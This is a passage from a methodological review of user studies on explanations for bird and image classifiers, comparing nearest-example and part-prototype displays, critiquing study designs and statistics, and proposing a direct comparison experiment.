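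*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interactive displays could reduce clutter and ambiguity in explanations. Its 24 participants saw mock-up heatmaps, concepts and part-prototypes for birds, but no nearest examples. Each kind of explanation had a fixed version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version showed the name of a bird part when participants pointed at the explanation. The second had a slider that hid the less important parts, and the third let participants change features such as wing color and see how the prediction changed.

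Across the three kinds of explanation, participants significantly preferred the version with part names to the fixed one. Twelve participants found the editing version overwhelming. It offered two options for each of six bird parts, or 64 versions of every photograph, and in 61 of 72 trials people undid each change before trying another. Naming the parts looks like an easy improvement for ambiguous prototypes. The study does not show whether the names help people notice wrong labels, because the participants' task was to identify the parts that mattered most and least to the classifier.

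### Training images against heatmaps

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between explanations, and collected 4,970 choices. They ran separate surveys for images, short texts, spoken words and heart recordings. The image survey used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes such as ship and airplane.

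Each of the 15 questions in Jeyakumar and colleagues' image survey showed a photograph, the predicted class and two explanations, and participants picked the better explanation. Five of the six explanation methods marked regions of the photograph, and the sixth showed the training images closest to it in the network's last convolutional layer. The researchers excluded people who answered too quickly or failed too many check questions.

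Participants chose the training images in 89.6% of the questions that offered them. Grad-CAM++, a heatmap method, came second at 50.8%. Participants chose one of two options in each question, so the six methods' rates must average 50%, and the high rate for training images lowers the others.

Participants also preferred training examples for spoken words (70.9%) and heart recordings (84.8%), but not for texts (43.7%), where the closest examples often seemed unrelated to the input. The researchers did not expect most participants to be able to read the heart recordings, and included the true label in that survey's check questions. The result for heart recordings suggests that people can strongly prefer an explanation without being able to judge the prediction it supports.

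Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that the preferred methods are the most appealing to lay people, not inherently superior. On dog breeds, nearest examples made people less accurate than no explanation. How the researchers drew the heatmaps may also have affected the outcome. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, the conference that accepted the paper, asked in a published review whether SHAP, one of the five region-marking methods, would have done better with a sharper overlay.

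The survey does not contradict the Merlin interviews, because its participants could not choose part-prototypes. They also judged familiar objects, for which a similar picture may be enough explanation, whereas a birder trying to tell two wrens apart wants to know which marks to look at.

### Self-ratings in HIVE

HIVE's participants rated their understanding of the method after reading the introduction, after finishing the task and after learning their score. They used a five-point scale, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". They also stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. The table gives the results for part-prototypes, with the required accuracy advantage in percentage points.

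| Study | Understanding after introduction | After task | After score | Required advantage, low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, accept-or-reject | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| ProtoPNet, four-way choice | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| ProtoTree, accept-or-reject | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| ProtoTree, accept-or-reject, second version | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
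| ProtoTree, four-way choice | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Average of all 19 HIVE studies | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.9 |

Participants' average rating of their own understanding fell significantly, from 3.8 to 3.5, after they saw their scores. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* reports that nobody wrote that they had expected to do worse. Between the last two ratings, participants learned their scores but nothing new about the method, so the earlier ratings seem to have at least partly reflected how well people thought they were doing.

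The ratings were also a poor guide to which method worked best. In the four-way choice task on birds, participants who saw GradCAM explanations gave the lowest average rating after the task (3.5), although they had the highest accuracy on photographs the classifier had labeled correctly. Those who saw BagNet explanations gave the highest rating (4.0) but were much less accurate on those photographs. With 50 people per study, part of the half-point gap could be due to chance.

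Participants wanted a model without explanations to be more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that people prefer a model with explanations. The low-risk example was identifying birds for science or education, the medium-risk one was automatic grocery checkout, and the high-risk one was self-driving cars. Opinions differed widely. One participant would have given up explanations for a single percentage point of accuracy, while others wanted a large improvement because they could not check a model without explanations.

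The required advantage is hard to interpret as the value of an explanation, because people may have had a target accuracy in mind. Someone who thinks a self-driving car needs a model that is right 88% of the time could enter 88% without caring about explanations. The figures from the accept-or-reject studies fit this reading. The explained models ranged in accuracy from 66.7% to 81.7%, but adding the average advantage required for high-risk uses brings every total to between 84% and 89%. The least accurate model had the largest required advantage, 17.5 or 17.6 points depending on the study, although nothing suggests that its explanations were the most valuable. The totals vary more in the four-way studies, from 78% to 91%. The choice was also hypothetical, since participants never used a model without explanations.

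### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured preference and performance in the same people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. It explained half of its recommendations with four photographs of similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

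Of the 65 people who saw both explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, 65% trusted them more and 68% found them more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% with the lists. The question had two possible answers, so participants who answered incorrectly were agreeing with the AI's mistake. This overtrust occurred 37% of the time with the photographs and 52% with the lists. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ significantly (78% and 81%).

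The experiment shows that people can prefer the explanation that leaves them worse at catching errors. In the ultrasound study, by contrast, clinicians who rated the prototypes more helpful also tended to improve more. The experiment does not show that nearest examples reduce overtrust in general, because the researchers designed the AI's mistakes and some were easy to see in the photographs. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four similar meals made the mistake clear. The nearest birds in the CUB experiments often did not reveal the AI's mistakes.

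In a second experiment, 183 other people predicted the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. Unlike in the first experiment, most people (62%) preferred the photographs, although they were equally accurate with both explanations (64%). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, so they preferred the kind that took less effort. People making their own decisions could follow the AI without studying the explanations.

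Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. The same could be true of the Merlin interviews, where participants spent much of an hour discussing explanations on Zoom. Their preferences may be different outdoors, when they have little time to identify a bird.

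### What people would use explanations for

Of the 20 Merlin users, 14 wanted to use explanations to learn to identify birds without the app, which was the most common use mentioned. Seven wanted explanations to help them decide when to trust an identification. None of the bird experiments described above tested whether participants could identify birds better afterward without help. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Goyal and colleagues and by Pazzani and colleagues, in which explanations helped students learn to tell two bird species apart.

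Overtrust also does more harm when people learn from the explanations. One participant pointed out that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification could teach people to look for the wrong marks. They might then repeat the mistake on their own, and an experiment in which people only accept or reject the model's answers would count only the first error.

Four people wanted to know how to give the app better input. One already chose side views of the bird and brightened dark pictures before uploading them. Another asked about heatmaps and nearest examples, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Three participants with a strong background in AI wanted to send corrections to the developers. One suggested tapping a matched region to report that it was not part of the bird, similar to how people mark faulty prototypes in ProtoPDebug. Another wanted to point out which training photograph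 really looked most like the input.

Before they saw any mock-ups, eight participants asked for the app's confidence in its answer. Many users would probably want such a number in displays like HIVE's, which left out the similarity scores. However, some participants found the numbers in the concept explanations overwhelming.

Users may also ignore explanations. Half of the participants said they would not go far out of their way to learn how Merlin's AI works, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Many would probably study an explanation only if it took little effort, whereas HIVE's participants had to rate every pair of image parts.

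## Weaknesses of the designs and how far results can be compared

To find out whether whole images or image parts explain a classifier better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one or the other, use the same photographs and labels for both, and measure people's decisions. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with real nearest-example explanations and a real ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. Searches of a large preprint server and the web found none, but they did not cover the medical papers in PubMed.

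*Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) reports the closest experiment, in which 163 people saw training images as explanations, sometimes with a box around one important feature. The researchers split 24 misclassified photographs at random into two sets. One group of 82 people saw the first set without boxes and the second with them, and the other 81 saw the reverse. Because each photograph appeared in both forms, differences between photographs could not favor either form. But the boxes came from a heatmap method, so the experiment did not test learned prototypes. Neither did the 2022 experiment that hid the boxes of EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr.

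### The main studies side by side

Without a direct experiment, readers can only compare results across studies. The table lists the features that matter most for such a comparison.

| Study | Task | Chance | Label on screen | Wrong predictions | People and trials | No-explanation group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest examples and heatmaps, 2021 | Accept-or-reject | 50% | Shown, with confidence | 67% | 320 in all, 30 trials each | Yes |
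| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022 (kNN, EMD-Corr, CHM-Corr) | Accept-or-reject | 50% | Shown, with confidence | 50% | About 60 per display, 30 trials each | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2023 (PCNN) | Accept-or-reject | 50% | Shown, with confidence | About 50% | 33 and 27, 30 trials each | No |
| HIVE, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree | Accept-or-reject | 50% | Hidden | 50% | 50 per model, 10 trials each | No |
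| HIVE, ProtoPNet | Four-way choice | 25% | Hidden | None | 50, 4 trials each | No |
| HIVE, ProtoTree | Four-way choice | 25% | Hidden | None | 50, 10 trials each | No |
| Borycki and colleagues, 2025 (EPIC) | Accept-or-reject | 50% | Not named in the question | Random sample | 60 per dataset, 20 trials each | No |
| *This Looks Like Those* (ProtoPNet, ProtoConcepts) | Model prediction, two options | 50% | Two options without probabilities | Random sample | About 50 per model, 10 trials each | No |
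| Davoodi and colleagues | Model prediction | Varies by photograph | Class numbers | Filtered sample | 607 explanations in all | No |
| Nicolson and colleagues (ultrasound) | Estimate of age | None | Shown | Does not apply | 10 clinicians, 65 images in 3 stages | Yes, the same clinicians |

Most studies of nearest examples showed people the label, while most studies of part-prototypes hid it. Among the studies with lay participants, only those of nearest examples included a group that saw no explanation. Any difference in results between the two kinds of explanation could therefore come from these design choices.

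### Why 33% and 46% cannot be ranked

In a 2022 study, people who saw kNN examples caught 33% of the classifier's errors on CUB. In HIVE, people who saw ProtoPNet's matches caught 46%. The difference between these two results does not by itself show that image parts protect people better from wrong labels.

However, the ProtoPNet group also rejected far more correct predictions, accepting 73.2% of them compared with 96.28% for the kNN group. The signal detection index d′, which separates skill from readiness to say yes, reverses the order, with 1.35 for kNN and 0.53 for ProtoPNet. That ranking is no more reliable, partly because d′ is unstable when people accept nearly every correct prediction, but mainly because the groups did different things.

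The kNN group saw a species name, a confidence score and six sample pictures of the species before each decision, while HIVE's participants saw none of these. The classifiers also made different mistakes. The kNN was right on 85.46% of the CUB test images, and HIVE's ProtoPNet was right on 79.9% after the researchers pruned 331 of its prototypes. A less accurate classifier may make more errors that people can easily spot.

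Chance adds further uncertainty. HIVE's participants differed so much that the true average for ProtoPNet could be about ten points above or below 46%.

Researchers can sometimes compare treatments from two studies through a third that both included. The 2021 study and HIVE both tested GradCAM heatmaps. In the 2021 study, people were 3.4 points less accurate with nearest examples than with GradCAM on dogs, but 3.5 points more accurate on ImageNet. In HIVE, balanced accuracy on birds was 7.2 points higher with ProtoPNet than with GradCAM. Subtraction puts ProtoPNet ahead of nearest examples by 10.6 points using the dog result and 3.7 points using the ImageNet result. Neither figure is very reliable, because the difference depends on the dataset and HIVE used different classifiers for GradCAM and ProtoPNet.

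### Real error rates

Most of the accept-or-reject studies used as many wrong predictions as correct ones, which makes rejection look more useful than it would be in practice. If people accept a share *h* of correct predictions and reject a share *r* of wrong ones, their accuracy depends on the error rate *e*:

$$A(e) = (1-e)\,h + e\,r$$

The PCNN study shows how much this matters. Its classifier was right on 88.59% of the CUB test images, so its real error rate is 11.41%. With five examples from the top class, *h* is 90.99% and *r* is 22.28%. With one example from each of five classes, *h* is 79.78% and *r* is 49.31%.

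| Share of wrong predictions | Examples from the top class | Examples from five classes | Accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.41% (the real rate) | 83.2% | 76.3% | 88.6% |
| 29% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| 50% (the study) | 56.6% | 64.5% | 50.0% |

At the real error rate, both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every label. The five-class display does better than the top-class display only when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. It starts to do better than accepting every label at almost the same error rate, so there is hardly any error rate at which the top-class display is the best choice.

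Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong label and rejecting a correct one. Out of 1,000 photographs, people would catch about 31 more wrong labels with the five-class display than with the top-class display, but they would also reject about 99 more correct ones. The five-class display is better if accepting a wrong label does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which may be true for a medical diagnosis but probably isn't for a bird identification app.

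The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way at a lower error rate, but someone who rarely sees a wrong label may become more willing to accept labels, which would bring both groups closer to 88.6%. Under the usual normal-distribution assumptions, a person with the five-class group's d′ of 0.82 would beat blind acceptance by less than 0.1 percentage points, even with the best possible threshold. Such a person can't tell right labels from wrong ones well enough to improve much on a classifier that is already right nearly nine times in ten.

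The 2022 kNN group, by contrast, would be right about 87% of the time on ordinary CUB images, slightly more often than blind acceptance (85.46%). The top-class display in the PCNN study looks much the same, but its users' accuracy is more than five points below blind acceptance. The usefulness of nearest examples evidently depends on which errors the classifier makes and who the participants are, as well as on the type of display.

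People could also judge only the classifier's low-confidence labels, which are more often wrong. PCNN's published rates are not enough to predict how well this would work, because they combine easy and hard photographs.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that researchers want to detect a difference of δ points between two groups. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of people per group is approximately

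$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. In the 2022 CUB study, σ was about 7.5 points, so 35 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. HIVE's scores for correct or wrong predictions alone varied by about 30 points, which would require 565 people.

This gap arises partly because HIVE asked each person fewer questions. Someone with a 50% chance of catching each error could catch anywhere from none to all five in a set of five. Over 30 questions, luck mostly evens out. The table compares the observed spread in people's scores with the spread that luck alone would produce if everyone had the same ability.

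| Score | Answers per person | Observed spread | Spread from luck alone | People per group for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, CUB, 2022 | 30 | 7.5 points | 8.7 points | 35 |
| Errors caught, PCNN with five classes | 15 | 17.3 points | 12.9 points | 187 |
| Errors caught, HIVE | 5 | About 30 points | 22 points | 565 |

The rest of the gap arises because some people accept predictions more readily than others. This strongly affects the share of errors they catch but mostly cancels out in overall accuracy, because a lenient person does better on correct predictions and worse on wrong ones. HIVE's ProtoTree group had a standard deviation of only 15.2 points in overall accuracy over ten questions, and with that spread 145 people per group would be enough.

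With 50 people per group, HIVE could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more in errors caught. The 2022 study could detect a difference of about four points in overall accuracy. HIVE is large enough to show that people accept many wrong predictions, but too small to rank most of the displays by how many errors people catch.

Adding participants does not make up for using too few photographs. Five people worked through each of HIVE's ten image sets, so the ProtoPNet result in the four-way choice task is based on at most 40 photographs. The 2022 study sampled 600 photographs for each display on each dataset, and about three people judged each photograph.

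Some recent studies are much smaller. *PiPS* (2026), which adds prototype explanations to programs that label every pixel of an image, evaluated these explanations with 26 valid responses to an online form, and each participant answered only some of the questions. A study of that size can show whether people broadly like an explanation, but is too small to establish that one method is a few points better than another.

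### Copied baselines and mismatched error bars

Borycki and colleagues print EPIC's results in the same tables as results copied from earlier papers, which wrongly suggests that the methods were compared in one controlled study. Even the two ProtoPNet rows come from different papers, HIVE for the accept-or-reject task and *This Looks Like Those* for the two-way task.

The numbers after the plus-or-minus signs make this worse, because they measure different things:

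| Row in the two-way table, CUB | Printed value | What the second number measures |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.55 ± 0.497 | Spread of single answers, each right or wrong |
| InfoDisent | 0.647 ± 0.131 | Spread of people's average scores |
| ProtoPNet | 0.515 ± 0.052 | Margin of error of the group average |

The EPIC paper's caption labels all of them standard deviations. The formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)) gives 0.497 for any set of yes-or-no results with an average of 0.55. That figure does not measure how much people's scores differed, so it does not show that they varied almost ten times as much with EPIC as with ProtoPNet.

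EPIC's *p*-values also seem to treat each answer as if it came from a different person, since they match a test on about 600 separate answers per dataset. In HIVE's accept-or-reject task, the 46.4% for ProtoPNet is based on 250 answers from 50 people. Treating those answers as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points, but the spread between people gives 5.1. A study that uses the smaller figure will find too many significant differences.

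### Who took part and what they saw

Several groups removed people with low scores, which can distort a comparison even when the rule is the same for everyone. Suppose people average 60% with one display and 65% with another, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points in both groups. Dropping everyone at or below 55% removes a quarter of the first group but only 9% of the second. The averages rise to 63.2% and 66.4%, so a real difference of five points appears as about three.

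In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues applied this 55% cutoff, which reduced the number of ImageNet participants from 360 to 354. On CUB, they report 355 participants both before and after. This is surprising, because a normal distribution with the kNN group's mean and spread would put about five of the group's 59 participants at or below the cutoff. They may have applied the cutoff only to ImageNet, or the first CUB count may already exclude the low scorers.

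Participants in that study had to answer every screening question correctly, and the published examples show these questions with the explanation from the participant's own group. If one group's explanation made the test easier, weaker participants would have passed more often in that group.

The comparison in *CoProNN* (2024) was sounder in one respect, because Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann randomly assigned 80 people to see either the classifier's predictions alone or the predictions with a concept-based explanation. Each person judged ten images, two of them misclassified. But the researchers then dropped anyone with fewer than four correct answers, which left 41 people in one group and 34 in the other. They had chosen this cutoff from a pilot study, so they could not adjust it to the results, but it still selected people by the outcome the study was meant to measure. Checking attention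 before assigning people to groups would avoid this.

Researchers also simplified the displays in different ways. The kNN display showed at most five of the 20 images that voted. HIVE removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights but kept up to ten matches. In preliminary tests in 2022, Nguyen and colleagues found the formats of several part-based methods too dense for lay people, which helps to explain why their large experiments had no part-prototype group. Anyone comparing the published results is therefore comparing a short version of the kNN explanation with a long but incomplete version of the ProtoPNet one.

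Most participants knew little about the birds they judged. Ford and Keane point out that prototype methods often assume some familiarity with the subject, which non-experts may lack. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues avoided this problem by using everyday classes such as toasters. But people can recognize a toaster without help, and in 2022, participants judging ImageNet images did best with no explanation. A suitable test needs images that people cannot label on their own but can learn to compare.

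*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a way to find out what participants know. In a study of explanations for animal images, participants first stated which features they expected to matter, and the researchers later compared these with the explanations the participants preferred. The paper concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough and recommends adding questions to check people's answers. In a bird study, researchers could use such questions to learn whether someone accepted a wrong label because the matched part was irrelevant or because they did not know what to look for.

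### Substitutes for participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers also evaluate prototypes with computed scores. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) provides software with 22 such measures, 13 of them new, and applies them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. These measures can reveal a prototype that covers the background, but they do not measure how people would use it. For heatmaps, *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* reports almost no correlation between how well they covered the object and how confident people were in the prediction.

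Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (*Beyond Proxy Metrics*, 2026) propose using multimodal language models, which process both text and images, in place of human participants. They ran adapted versions of five human studies on 14 models and compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The part closest to this subject tested whether explanations help people rely on an AI when they should, but it used census records instead of photographs. People had been most accurate with advice and similar examples, less accurate with no advice, and least accurate with advice and highlighted features. All 14 models produced a positive correlation with the human results, but this is weak evidence because a random ordering of three conditions would do so half the time. Four models reproduced the human order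 exactly. No condition gave advice without an explanation, so even a perfect match would not show that a model can predict what the explanation adds.

A second version with short biographies worked poorly because the models were already very accurate without advice. The same could happen with birds, since a model that recognizes a California Gull can reject "Western Gull" without the explanation that a lay person needs.

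According to Kenny and colleagues, a model standing in for people should still rank explanations correctly if its estimates of people's scores are wrong by a similar amount for each explanation. Suppose people score 65% with whole images and 62% with image parts. A model that scores 85% and 82% gets the order right, but one that scores 85% and 86% gets it wrong, because its error differs by four points between the two displays, more than the real difference of three. The gaps between displays in the bird studies are often this small, and Kenny and colleagues warn that rankings are fragile when explanations have similar effects.

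More samples do not solve this. The models recovered 93.4% of their full-data pairwise orders with 100 samples and 96.7% with 300, but these figures measure each model's consistency with its own results, not its agreement with people. Repeated runs of a model also do not reproduce the differences between people, so researchers cannot use them to determine how many participants they need. Nor can they use the method to estimate overtrust, because it relies on rankings instead of exact scores.

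Kenny and colleagues do not want to replace user testing with language models. For now, the models would be most useful for finding confusing instructions or narrowing a long list of displays before a human study. Before using them for more than this with image classifiers, researchers would have to show that the models reproduce known results on photographs, such as the effect of adding rival species.

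### A design for a direct comparison

An experiment could compare the two kinds of explanation using one ProtoPNet and a kNN classifier that uses the same network's features. The researchers would keep only the CUB test photographs that both classifiers label the same way. Each explanation would then come from a classifier that actually assigned that label, and all participants could judge the same decisions. However, errors shared by both classifiers may be harder to spot than typical errors.

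Before recruiting participants, the researchers should check that ProtoPNet's explanations reflect its decisions, using two tests from the scheme that Le and colleagues recommend. Removing the matched region should lower the similarity score, and removing the prototype should change the prediction. Le and colleagues found no study of prototypes in medical imaging that used both tests.

People would be assigned at random to four groups, all with the photograph, the label and ProtoPNet's confidence on the screen.

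| Group | What else people see |
|---|---|
| Label only | Nothing |
| Warning | A note that people tend to accept too many wrong labels |
| Whole images | The five nearest training images of the predicted species, with similarity scores |
| Image parts | ProtoPNet's five strongest matches for the predicted species, with similarity scores |

Comparing people who see an explanation with the label-only group shows whether the explanation helps at all. Buçinca and colleagues included a similar group in their meal experiment, along with a group without AI. Comparing them with the warning group shows whether the explanation does more than make people cautious. None of the bird experiments tested this.

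Each person would judge 40 photographs, half of them with wrong labels, drawn from a pool of 400. With 200 people per group, 20 people would judge each photograph in each display. If scores had a standard deviation of nine points, about the highest in the 2022 CUB study, the experiment could detect a three-point difference in accuracy, even after correcting for three planned comparisons: image parts against whole images, and each of these against the warning. At the 2022 study's pay of $13.50 an hour and 25 minutes per person, the 800 participants would cost about $4,500 before platform fees.

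A better study would run attention checks before random assignment and keep everyone who finished in the main analysis, whatever their score. The researchers would report how many correct and wrong predictions each person accepted, so that others could calculate d′ and the accuracy at any error rate. The statistical model should allow for differences between photographs as well as between people.

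Two further runs would answer questions this one leaves open. In the first, only 20% of the labels would be wrong, close to ProtoPNet's real error rate, to test whether people become more accepting when errors are rare. In the second, experienced birders would judge the same photographs. If birders caught many more errors with image parts than with the label alone, and lay people did not, the prototypes would contain useful evidence that lay people cannot interpret. If the explanations did not help birders either, the matches would more likely be at fault.
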